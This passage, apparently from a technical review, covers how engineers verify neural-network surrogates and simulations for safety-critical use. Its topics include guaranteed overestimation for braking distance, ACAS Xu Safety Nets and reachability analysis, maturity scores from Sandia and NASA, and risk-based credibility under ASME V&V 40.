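*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) presents a method that guarantees overestimation with certainty, rather than with some probability, for reference models whose output never falls when an input rises. Braking distance, for example, never falls as touchdown speed increases.

Suppose the distance in metres is a quarter of the square of the speed in metres per second. It is 900 m at 60 m/s and 1,225 m at 70 m/s. The method requires the surrogate to predict at least 1,225 m at 60 m/s, the bottom of the interval. If the surrogate's output never falls as speed rises either, it must predict at least 1,225 m throughout the interval, where the true distance is never more than that. In general, let $f$ be the reference model and $g$ the surrogate, and let $a$ and $b$ be the lower and upper corners of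 a box of input values. For every $x$ in the box,

$$g(x)\ge g(a)\ge f(b)\ge f(x)$$

The first and last steps hold because neither function decreases, and the middle step is the requirement at the corner. Each such requirement is a majoring point. If the boxes cover the whole domain, a finite number of checks guarantees an overestimate throughout it.

A network's output never decreases as its inputs increase if its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. Gauffriau and colleagues trained such networks with a heavier penalty for predictions that are too low, then checked that the predictions were not too low at any majoring point. If a network fails this check, the engineer can enlarge and retrain it.

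The required overestimate depends on the size of the boxes. In the example, the surrogate is at least 325 m too high at 60 m/s, but with intervals of 1 m/s it would need to be only 30 m too high. Narrower boxes need more points, and as with any grid, the number of points rises steeply with the number of inputs. The method therefore splits boxes only where the reference model changes substantially, but Gauffriau and colleagues accept that the number of inputs must stay moderate.

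They tested the method on an Airbus simulation with six inputs, whose output decides whether an action is safe during flight:

| Surrogate | Root-mean-square error | Overestimates in tests | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary network plus 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Majoring points on a grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Majoring points adapted to the data | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

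The guarantee made the error about 94 times as large. Most of the increase came from the boxes rather than the network's fit, since the required values on the grid were on average 263 above the true ones. A grid of 150,000 points allows only about seven values for each of the six inputs. Gauffriau and colleagues considered the results acceptable for the application. The network stores about 17,000 numbers, roughly a tenth of the size of the dataset, so it fits on an onboard computer.

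The ordinary network plus 300 had almost the same error and no underestimates in the tests. The benefit of the guarantee is clearer in a simpler experiment on a function of one variable with sudden jumps. A network shifted up by 0.5 still underestimated 0.5% of test points and had an error of 0.59. The network trained on a grid of majoring points had no underestimates and an error of 0.23, because it added a large margin near the jumps and a small one elsewhere.

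Both methods first appeared in early workshop papers, and later work relaxed some of their restrictions. Ducoffe described a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output over each box and compares them with the reference model's value at the corner, so the network no longer has to be monotonic. If the limits are too loose, the program divides the box further without running the reference model again. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) combines the two kinds of guarantee. It uses samples to bound the gap between a surrogate and the original function with a stated confidence, then proves that the surrogate satisfies a property with enough margin to cover that gap. In 2025, a tutorial at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, still used the braking problem as its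 running example.

### When no direction is safe

Ducoffe calls braking distance a special case because overestimating it is equivalent to safety. Many quantities have no single safe direction of error. A satellite can shake violently if one of its natural frequencies matches a vibration of the rocket, so predicting a frequency too high or too low may hide the danger. Larsen and Raju describe engineers shifting the frequencies up and down by about 15% and designing for the worst result. Extra material can also do harm. According to NASA's monograph, a very thick reinforcement around an opening in a cylinder can cause the wall beside it to buckle. Where the safe direction is unclear, engineers can build one surrogate that overestimates and another that underestimates, as Gauffriau and colleagues suggest, and require the design to be safe across the whole interval between them.

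Engineers also sometimes use a large safety factor in place of evidence. Zipay and colleagues found spacecraft teams using a factor of 2.0 to justify leaving structures untested. Early in the Shuttle programme, engineers had agreed on that figure for modifications to payloads that had already passed strength tests. Other teams then copied it for structures that nobody had tested. Zipay and colleagues reject the practice because a high factor can't make up for a misunderstood load path or a brittle material.

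A safety factor covers a load missing from the analysis only by luck. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5g, and landed safely. But in 1991 a thrust reverser on a Boeing 767 deployed by accident during flight, and the aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board. A conservative surrogate has the same limitation. If the braking model leaves out standing water on the runway, a network can overestimate the model's stopping distance on every landing and still predict a shorter distance than the aircraft needs.

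## Neural network surrogates in aircraft systems

When a surrogate tells a pilot which way to turn, an error in either direction may cause the collision that the advice was meant to prevent. Developers of collision-avoidance systems have therefore tried to make neural networks agree with their reference model in every case, which is possible because the reference model is a finite table.

### Tables too large for the aircraft

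The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that detect an approaching aircraft, the intruder, and recommend a manoeuvre. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, recommends climbing or descending, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, also recommends turns. The horizontal part of ACAS Xu chooses once a second from five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

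Engineers work out the advisories in advance. They divide all possible encounters into a grid of states, each a combination of distance, bearing, heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory. They set penalties for near-collisions and unnecessary alerts, and estimate how likely each state is to lead to each other state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the equation for the score $Q$ of advisory $a$ in state $s$:

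$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward or penalty, $T$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A program starts with every score at zero and applies the equation repeatedly until the scores converge. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

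The table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeded 2 GB, and a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

Researchers proposed training neural networks to reproduce the scores. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, report that 45 small networks totaling 2.4 MB replaced a two-gigabyte table. Julian and Kochenderfer did the same for two simplified open-source systems. Their horizontal networks replaced a 40.6 MB table with 442 KB of networks and matched the table's advisory 97.9% of the time. Their vertical networks reduced 1.22 GB to 103 KB and matched 94.9% of the time, but part of that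 reduction came from dropping an input, because these networks handle only intruders in level flight.

Such averages overstate accuracy in difficult states because most states are easy. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) found that 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict" when the intruder is more than 10,000 feet away, compared with 15% below 5,000 feet. Their networks were less accurate at short range.

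### Storing every disagreement

Damour and colleagues treat the table as an exact specification because the authorities have already accepted the standardised tables, so any network advisory that differs from the table's is an error. They proposed a hybrid design that keeps the parts of the table where the network might disagree. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, developed this design further in August 2026 and released the first open-source version. Both groups call the stored part a safety net, but the 2026 study also uses "Safety Net" for the whole system.

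To build one, engineers first train the networks on the whole table. They hold back no test data because the networks will only ever receive grid states and so don't need to generalise. Next they run the networks on every grid state and compare the results with the table. Wherever the two differ, they store the state and its correct advisory. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and searches the stored cases for it. It runs a network only if it finds no match.

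The combined system therefore agrees with the table in every grid state, however poor the networks are. A worse network only adds to the list of stored cases. The results for the two simplified systems were:

| System | Grid states | Network agreement | Stored cases | Networks | Stored data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.15 million | 99.65% | about 7,500 | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
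| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | about 814,000 | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

An answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, far below the one second available.

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB they give for an ACAS X table. The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller than that table, and the vertical one about 18 times smaller. But the simplified systems' own tables are only about 9 and 6 times larger than their Safety Nets, and they store a score for every advisory, whereas the Safety Nets keep only the best one. A plain table that stored only the best advisory, using one byte per state, would need about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, each smaller than the corresponding Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better encoding would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB,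 but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain vertical table to about 17 MiB.

The study therefore demonstrates exact agreement more convincingly than memory savings. The full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each subsystem, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version, and nobody has yet built a Safety Net of that size. A full-size Safety Net might also have to store the scores, which ACAS X uses to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

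### Between the grid points

Aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. The original system interpolates the scores between neighbouring points, while the 2026 Safety Net rounds to the nearest one. Its bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 21,000 feet, this shifts the intruder's position sideways by more than 1,600 feet, over three times the 500-foot distance that defines a near mid-air collision. The Safety Net guarantees that the pilot gets the advisory for the nearest grid point, which may differ from the one the interpolated table would give. Jia and Rinard cite simulations in which looking up the nearest point worked well.

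Rounding a network's inputs makes the network much easier to check. Jia and Rinard's horizontal system has 860,672 possible rounded inputs, and their larger network processed them all in 0.87 seconds. A conventional verification program took 171 seconds to check one property of the same network on unrounded inputs. Engineers can also run the complete check on the software that will fly, so small differences in arithmetic can't invalidate the result.

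Damour and colleagues instead checked continuous regions. They divided the state space into boxes with table entries at the corners. A network passes in a box if every advisory it gives anywhere inside appears at one of the corners. In 87% of boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so a network passes only if it gives that advisory throughout the box. The condition is weaker in the other boxes. If one corner has a strong left turn and another a strong right turn, either counts as correct anywhere in the box.

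### Bounding a network's output over a region

A box contains infinitely many points, so a program that checks it has to reason about the network's internal calculations. Most of these networks consist of units that return zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and calculates

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an output between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. If the output must stay below 1.5, this quick bound is too loose to prove that it does. Splitting the input range at zero makes one term zero in each half, and the bound becomes exactly 1.

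Exact methods work through the combinations of active and inactive units. If $k$ units could be either active or inactive, there are up to $2^k$ combinations, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 units. The problem is NP-complete, and the known exact methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. In practice, engineers compute quick bounds first, then use exact methods on the cases those bounds don't settle.

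Damour and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to compute the quick bounds on 304,000 boxes and another 48 to 63 hours to run the exact methods. These boxes covered a single pair of aircraft speeds, with both aircraft at the same altitude. Covering all speeds would require about 36.8 billion boxes and take more than 600 years on the same computer.

### From correct advisories to safe encounters

Reachability analysis tests whether the aircraft will miss each other, which agreement with the table doesn't prove. It follows every possible encounter through time. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states into cells and used a verification program to list the advisories that the networks might give in each cell. From the aircraft's possible accelerations or turn rates, they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, then repeated the step until no new cells appeared. If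 none of the reachable cells includes a near-collision, the system is safe under the assumed motions. The method overestimates what is reachable, so it may find near-collisions that couldn't happen.

In the reachability analysis, the vertical system avoided near-collisions even when accelerations differed from the assumed values by up to 5 feet per second squared. A three-second delay in the pilot's response made near-collisions reachable because the networks kept reversing their advisories, but preventing repeated reversals made them unreachable again. The horizontal system kept the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart, though slightly looser limits on the turn rates made near-collisions reachable. Listing the horizontal advisories took 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours, even with both aircraft's speeds fixed.

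Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, let the aircraft's speeds vary and worked backwards from near-collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight. Their search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks failed to prevent a near-collision. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back toward that path.

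Random simulation could easily have missed many of these failures. With the aircraft converging in altitude, simulation averaged one near-collision in about 21 million encounters. In 150 million such encounters, none of the near-collisions involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an aircraft flying at 964. Bak and Tran proved safety for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with rounded inputs. They tested only the networks, so it's unclear how many of the failures also occur with the table. A Safety Net would reproduce any that do.

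### Airbus's stress surrogates

An aircraft's maintenance schedule usually assumes that the whole fleet has had similarly hard use. Airbus wants to calculate the stresses on each aircraft from its own flights, which requires a fast surrogate for the structural simulation. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) tests prototype networks that predict 81 stresses from 216 loads.

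The requirement was that changing each load by up to 5% should change no predicted stress by more than 5%. For small stresses, the limit was a fixed amount instead of a percentage. Even testing only the two extremes of every load would take about $10^{65}$ runs, so the check combined three methods. An "attack" first searched for a change in the loads that broke the rule. Quick bounds were then used to try to prove that no such change existed, and an exact solver handled the remaining cases.

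For a network trained for 500 passes through the data, the attack broke the rule at 448 of 1,000 test points. The quick bounds proved stability at 529 others, and the exact solver proved it at the last 23. Together, the three methods took 320 seconds, compared with 1,091 for the exact solver alone. A network trained for two passes failed at 442 points, so longer training did not make the predictions more stable.

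An accurate surrogate can fail this test. Suppose two loads contribute +100 and −80 to a stress of 20. Raising the first contribution by 5% and shrinking the second by 5% gives 105 − 76 = 29, a 45% increase that an accurate surrogate should reproduce. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest looking at looser limits. Running the simulation on the loads found by the attack would show which failures come from errors in the surrogate. Conversely, a surrogate that always returned the same stresses would pass at every point.

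The proofs also cover only the neighbourhoods of the 1,000 test points. In his November 2024 slides, *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe describes attempts to train for stability. Using the quick bounds to train separate networks for the five most troublesome stresses reduced the attack's success rate by 5 to 10%.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, corresponds to the application domain of a surrogate. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides the description of an operational design domain into parameter ranges and the relations between parameters, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather.

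For ACAS Xu, Pagetti (2023) defines the domain as the ranges of the networks' inputs. This definition makes complete coverage possible but leaves out the pilot's reaction time, which affected safety in Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis. Other descriptions of the domain include reaction time and weather.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for test data that are sufficiently complete and representative across the whole domain. Its guidance suggests dividing the domain into small boxes. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that the guidance doesn't specify how to demonstrate completeness. They propose removing impossible or harmless combinations and requiring at least one test in every remaining box. For example, a large difference in altitude is harmless if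 the aircraft will pass within seconds. For a vertical collision-avoidance system, this removed about 60% of the boxes. One test per box doesn't rule out an error elsewhere in the box.

EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data, and concedes that the usual theoretical limits are too loose for large networks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets this objective exactly, because the engineers have compared it with the table in every grid state. That argument depends on also rounding the inputs to the grid in flight.

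In August 2026, the published version of EASA's guidance was still the second issue, from April 2024. A proposed third issue, released in June and covering AI more generally, was open for consultation. The industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, had not yet been published. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) used early drafts of the standard to build a certification argument for the hybrid ACAS Xu design. The argument links formal checks and performance measurements to the draft objectives for the learning process, though they cautioned that the final objectives might differ. Publication alone won't settle what a manufacturer must show, because authorities must first recognise a standard as an acceptable means of compliance, as *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based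 Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* explains.

### Where full agreement is out of reach

The horizontal Safety Net's networks have three inputs each, and the table already contains the correct output for every grid state. If each of the 2.15 million states required an hour-long simulation instead, the comparison would take about 245 years of computing time. No realistic grid could cover a domain with 216 inputs, as in the stress surrogates.

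The type of output also matters, because an advisory either matches the table's or doesn't, while a predicted stress will almost never equal the simulated one exactly, so engineers have to choose a tolerance. They also need to know something about how the reference model behaves between tested points, for example, that braking distance never falls as speed rises.

Finally, a Safety Net has a fallback that is always correct by its own specification, and the conditions for using it are known in advance. Maintenance engineers can also fall back on rerunning the structural simulation on the ground, but they first have to find out which predictions are wrong, and a network that returns only 81 stresses provides no residual to check.

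## Scoring the maturity of simulation evidence

A manager who sees only a simulation's final prediction can't tell how well the model was checked. The engineers may have compared it with dozens of experiments but never refined the grid. Sandia National Laboratories developed a scoring table, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, to make such gaps visible, and Oberkampf and colleagues introduced it in 2007. "Maturity" means how thoroughly engineers have built and checked a simulation for a particular application. The researchers were partly answering claims that more detailed physics always improves predictions and that a good enough scientist makes any simulation trustworthy.

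### Six elements and four levels

People who know the simulation well score each of six elements from 0 to 3. At level 0, the only evidence is personal judgement. Level 1 requires some informal checks, and level 2 requires some formal checks and some peer review. At level 3, the checks are formal and detailed, and independent reviewers have examined almost all of them. To reach a level, an element must meet the requirements of all lower levels too. Partial progress earns a fractional score, such as 1.5 for meeting half of the level 2 requirements. Level 0 is often good enough for an early scoping study, while level 3 suits a system that engineers certify mainly by simulation.

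Oberkampf and colleagues give an example, together with the levels that a project might require:

| Element | What the assessor asks | Score | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | How much of the real shape and structure does the model leave out? | 1 | 2 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | How much does the model rely on physics, and how much on fitted parameters? | 2 | 2 |
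| Code verification | Does the program solve its equations correctly? | 1 | 1 |
| Solution verification | Do numerical errors or user mistakes distort the results? | 0 | 2 |
| Model validation | How carefully have engineers compared the results with experiments? | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | How thoroughly have engineers studied the uncertainties and their effects? | 0 | 3 |

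This project has a fairly good physical model but little evidence about its predictions. Nobody has formally estimated the numerical error, and the engineers have run the simulation only with fixed inputs, so they don't know how much the answer could vary. The project meets its requirements for physics and code verification but is three levels below its requirement for uncertainty.

### What moves an element up a level

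The requirements for solution verification and validation show what each step involves:

| Level | Solution verification | Model validation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judgement only | Few, if any, comparisons with measurements |
| 1 | A study of how numerical errors affect some outputs; analysts check their own inputs and results | Limited comparisons, for outputs or conditions not directly relevant to the application |
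| 2 | Estimates show small errors in some outputs under some conditions; a more independent person checks inputs and results | Comparisons for some key outputs; well-known measurement uncertainty in most tests of single processes, but not in tests of several processes together |
| 3 | Estimates show small errors in all important outputs under all intended conditions; independent analysts repeat the important runs | Comparisons for all important outputs, with hardware and conditions close to the real application; most predictions of the combined tests made "blind", without seeing the measurements |

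For the heat exchanger in the section on the ASME standards, an engineer could start towards level 1 by running the simulation on two grids and noting how much the result changes. A third grid and a convergence index would be evidence for level 2. Level 3 would require similar estimates for every important output and flow rate. The level descriptions set no threshold for a "small" error.

A model can reach the higher levels of validation without agreeing closely with experiments. One whose predictions are off by 30% on every measurement could score 3 if the engineers had established that error carefully enough. Oberkampf and colleagues do require small numerical errors for the higher levels of solution verification, because a comparison with an experiment tests the physics only if those errors are small.

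For the same reason, they cap the validation and uncertainty scores at two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. In the example, solution verification is at 0, so neither score could exceed 2, however good the experiments were. An engineer who skipped verification and ran only the heat exchanger's middle grid would get a result just 0.2 °C below the measurement and miss a model error of about 1.0 °C.

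The limit offers fairly weak protection, though, because a validation score of 3 requires only level 1 in solution verification, where a qualitative judgement of the numerical error can be enough.

### Why the scores should not be averaged

The average score in the example is 0.83. If the engineers added every gap and fastener to the geometry, they could raise the first score from 1 to 3 and the average to 1.17, but they still wouldn't know the numerical error. Oberkampf and colleagues compare averaging the element scores to calculating a chain's strength by averaging the strength of its links. The levels are also only a ranking, so going from 0 to 1 may not be the same improvement as going from 2 to 3.

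They expected managers to demand a summary anyway, and suggested always reporting the lowest, average and highest scores together. In their example of a system with four subsystems, these scores are 0, 1.1 and 2. A manager who sees the zero knows to look for the weak element, which would not be apparent from the average alone.

### Maturity, accuracy and adequacy

The scores do not measure how accurate a prediction is or whether the simulation or the product meets its requirements. Oberkampf and colleagues had seen users mistake rising scores for rising accuracy. In their example, engineers begin to study uncertainty and find that the varying strength of welded joints has a large effect on a component. The uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1, but the predictions are no more accurate. The decision-maker now has a better idea of how far the real result could differ from the prediction.

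Some users would prefer a score that also showed whether the simulation was good enough, to make their decisions easier. The researchers left that judgment out of the score because they expected assessors to be more objective if they ignored the project's requirements while scoring. The project team can then set a required level for each element and compare the scores with those levels, as in the example. Scores that are adequate for choosing between early designs may be inadequate for certification.

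They also rejected a scale based on the decision-maker's tolerance for risk. Estimating the likelihood and harm of a failure can be a large project, tolerance for risk varies from person to person, and judging a risk acceptable already means comparing it with a requirement. But their own table doesn't fully separate maturity from risk, because its column headings link level 0 to "low consequence" uses and level 3 to certification.

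### The 2013 review

Sandia's second-generation maturity model divided the six elements into 25 narrower ones, and the third generation put more emphasis on the quality of the evidence. Even so, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues reported in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (2013) that assessments remained inconsistent and often had little effect.

In some assessments, one analyst quickly filled in the table, while others took a team several meetings. Even specialists could interpret the descriptions differently. The 2007 report was itself inconsistent about level 2, specifying external reviewers in its summary but allowing internal ones in its detailed descriptions. Past assessments mainly improved communication within the teams, and only a few led to changes in a programme. The reviewers encountered the view that "this was a waste of my time, my customer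 trusts me". They also rejected an unwritten rule that weapons work needed level 2, because simulations with lower scores often gave useful information.

They rewrote the descriptions, trained specialists to guide the assessments, and asked for teams that included a customer, an analyst, a software developer and an experimentalist. They also removed the word "maturity" and the headings about consequences from the levels, because people had treated the scores as grades.

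Four teams then tried the revised version, each in two or three meetings:

- The team studying airflow around a B61 bomb carried by an aircraft found a gap in its plan for validation and a need for better documentation. It called the scale too coarse at the bottom and "very discouraging".
- The team studying the safety of a whole system in events driven by heat found that its members often gave the same item quite different scores, and it reached agreement in an ad hoc way.
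- The team modelling a transistor realised that it needed a more formal check of input and output files.
- The team modelling a neutron tube saw value in the process but considered it too rigorous for its purpose and too costly to use everywhere.

The trials showed that the discussions could uncover real gaps, but they gave much less support to the scores, which varied even within a single team. The review also did not establish whether the model helps analysts do better work or whether its benefits justify its cost.

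After the trials, Hills and colleagues expanded the table from six elements to nine, although some teams had called it too complicated. The additions cover the customer's needs and the experimental data used for calibration and validation. Teams also had to meet conditions before scoring, such as having a ranked list of the physical phenomena that matter for the application.

The fourth generation also scores how the validation domain relates to the application domain. It gives 0 if nobody has compared them, 1 if they don't overlap, 2 if they partly overlap and 3 if the validation domain contains the whole application domain. The score depends on how engineers define the validation domain. In the earlier dropped-ball example, predicting a softball's fall from 40 m would score 1 under the narrow definition and 3 under the liberal one, with the same twelve tests.

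Hills and colleagues recommended freezing this version for several years because constant changes confused users. By 2018, Sandia was again using the original six elements and the term "maturity levels", according to the training slides *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* (Mullins, Beghini and colleagues, 2018).

### NASA's scales

In *Engineering Simulation Maturity Assessment*, NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, groups Sandia's model with NASA's credibility scale because both assess a simulation for a specific use. In its current standard, NASA-STD-7009B, NASA (2024) replaces a single assessment with two, one of the model's capability at the end of development and one of the results when engineers use it. The capability assessment has five factors: the origin and quality of the data, verification, validation, technical review, and management of the development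 process.

NASA's standard scores each factor from 0 to 4. Unlike Sandia's original model, it gives no partial credit, so a simulation that meets most of the conditions for level 3 on a factor stays at level 2. The standard also tells engineers not to combine the factors. A project sets its minimum levels separately, considering the consequences of a wrong decision and how much the simulation influences the decision.

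The most important difference is that NASA's levels require validation results that "compare favorably" with the evidence. At level 2, the key outputs must agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. At level 3, the data must come from the real system in a representative environment, and at level 4 all outputs must agree with data from the real system over its full operating range in its real environment. The inaccurate but thoroughly tested model that could score 3 on Sandia's scale would therefore not reach NASA's upper levels. A surrogate that engineers have compared only with its reference model couldn't reach level 3 either, however closely the two agree.

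The standard doesn't define "favorably" numerically, but it requires each project to record its own acceptance criteria for verification, validation and uncertainty. NASA also defines the domain of validation as the region where the model agrees acceptably with the evidence, which excludes any condition where the model failed its test. The definition used in earlier sections includes such conditions, with a large known error.

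### Adapting the scores to machine learning

Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* describes a version of the laboratory's credibility process for machine learning models, including surrogates for simulations. Engineers base an ordinary simulation on physics and use data to adjust or test it. A learned model depends mainly on its data, so Sandia asks developers to show first that the data are credible.

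The new version also has six elements. The data representation element covers whether the training, testing and validation data represent the relevant population. Another covers whether the model preserves the necessary physics, such as mirror symmetry in a flow. The other four cover software quality, whether the customer can understand the model's solutions, agreement with data kept out of training, and which uncertainties the developers can reduce.

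None of the six is called solution verification, so for a surrogate trained on simulation runs, the check on the data would have to include the simulation's own numerical and physical errors. These can dominate, as they did in the aerofoil study by Kirsch and colleagues. Sandia refined the framework using prototype models built from test and experimental data, which gives little evidence of how well the framework handles errors inherited from a simulation. NASA (2026) also added guidance on artificial intelligence models to the handbook for applying its own standard.

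### Do the scores help a decision-maker?

Barna Szabó argues on his simulation software company's blog that decision-makers need reliability, meaning a known accuracy in the quantity of interest. He says standards such as NASA's instead establish credibility, by which he means that engineers carried out suitable checks. In one of his examples, a spacecraft's designers must report every margin of safety to within 3%. A chart of scores from 0 to 4 can't show whether they have achieved that accuracy, and Szabó warns that following the standard may create an illusion of trustworthiness.

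Szabó also cites a 2024 journal article he wrote with Actis, which classifies a model development project as "improper" if, among other faults, its method can't estimate and control the numerical error in the quantities of interest. He considers most projects improper by this test. This claim is about modelling practice, so it doesn't establish that maturity scores mislead their users.

Sandia's researchers largely accept the point about numbers. Mullins and colleagues describe the maturity model as a tool for planning work and discussing the evidence, not "an absolute number or a score". Kelly, Rider and colleagues, in *I Don’t Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*, add that the model puts expert judgement in context and doesn't replace it. They wanted developers of computer hardware simulators to adopt it because they thought few of those simulators made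 defensible predictions. They argue that without verification and validation, decision-makers have to rely on faith in the modeller or the software.

This reply justifies using the assessment as a checklist, but both the 2007 report and the 2013 review found that people still read the levels as grades. Szabó's criticism is also stronger against the charts than against NASA's whole standard, which requires projects to set accuracy criteria but lets them choose the tolerances. In Sandia's example, the spacecraft's designers would learn from the two zeros that nobody had estimated the numerical error or the spread in results from uncertain inputs. Higher scores would indicate that such estimates exist, but the designers would still need the estimates themselves to know whether the margins were within 3%.

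## How regulators match evidence to the risk of a decision

A maturity score describes the evidence behind a simulation, but not how much evidence a particular decision needs. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, ties the amount of evidence required to how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The standard covers physics-based models of medical devices, though its committee considers it general enough for other fields.

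### From a question to a model's risk

The engineer first states the question of interest, such as whether an implant is strong enough, and the context of use, including any other evidence that will help answer the question.

Next, the engineer rates model influence and decision consequence, which together determine the model risk. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with the other evidence. For example, a diagnostic model has less influence when doctors also have scans and an examination. Decision consequence is the harm that could result from a wrong answer.

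Neither rating depends on the model's accuracy. Even a very accurate surrogate has high model risk if it provides the only evidence that a heart valve is safe.

The engineer then sets a goal for each of 13 credibility factors:

| Group | Credibility factors |
|---|---|
| Verification | Software quality assurance; checks of the code against known solutions; discretisation error; solver error; user error |
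| Validation | Form of the model; model inputs; test samples; test conditions; match between simulated and tested inputs; comparison of outputs |
| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities of interest; relevance of the validation to the context of use |

For each factor, the engineer lists possible activities in order of rigour and picks one that suits the model risk, generally a more rigorous one when the risk is higher. For discretisation error, the list might run from using a single mesh, to comparing two meshes, to estimating the error using three or more. If the finished work falls short of the goals, the engineer can improve the model, collect more evidence or narrow the context of use.

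The applicability factors concern the gap between the validation domain and the application domain. A model may predict the strain on an implant's flat surface very well, but that is only indirect evidence that it can predict the peak stress in a sharp corner. The engineer has to explain why the evidence still supports the intended use, and a weak explanation can undermine an otherwise excellent validation.

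### Choosing which knee implant to test

A tibial tray is the metal plate that an artificial knee rests on at the top of the shinbone. Manufacturers make each design in several sizes and test its fatigue resistance by clamping one side of a tray and repeatedly loading the other. To avoid testing every size, they can simulate the test for all of them and physically test only the one with the highest predicted stress.

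ASME's technical report VVUQ 40.1 (2026) applies V&V 40 to the fatigue resistance of a tray design. An earlier version of the example appears in NAFEMS's *Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (2020). In that version, the question of interest is whether a new tray design resists fatigue well enough. The context of use is that the model predicts peak stresses in the worst-case size or sizes, and physical tests supply the rest of the evidence. The model risk then determines how rigorously each of the 13 credibility factors must be addressed.

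The physical test reduces the model's influence, but perhaps by less than it appears to. If the model selects the wrong size for testing, a stronger tray passes and nobody tests the weaker one. A patient whose tray breaks will probably need another operation.

The model therefore has to rank the sizes correctly, which is easier than predicting each stress accurately. ASTM International describes a similar simulation in its *Standard Practice for Finite Element Analysis (FEA) of Metallic Orthopaedic Total Knee Tibial Components*. When one laboratory compared the simulation with strain gauges on a tray, the simulated stress was 6.8% too low at one location and 3.1% too high at another. ASTM advises manufacturers to account for this difference when choosing the worst-case size.

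Suppose the model predicts peak stresses of 300 MPa in one size and 290 MPa in another. If the first prediction is 3.1% too high and the second is 6.8% too low, the true stresses are 291 and 311 MPa, and the second size is the weaker one. With errors in that range, any size with a predicted stress above about 271 MPa could be the weakest, so a cautious manufacturer would test all of them. But if the predictions are 6.8% too low for every size, the ranking is still correct. Measurements at two locations on one tray can't show how much the errors vary between sizes, so the manufacturer would need measurements on at least two sizes.

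The narrow context of use makes applicability easier to defend because the model has to reproduce a laboratory test, and measurements from that test are directly relevant. ASTM notes that the loads in a patient's knee will generally differ from those in its simulation. A model that predicted how long the tray would last in a patient would need further evidence about the loads in the knee.

### Devices and drugs at the FDA

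The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews simulations that manufacturers submit as evidence for medical devices. Its final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), relies heavily on V&V 40 and extends the standard by recognising eight categories of evidence. These include bench tests and verification, as well as comparisons with living patients or animals and evidence that the model reproduces known behaviour that was not built into it.

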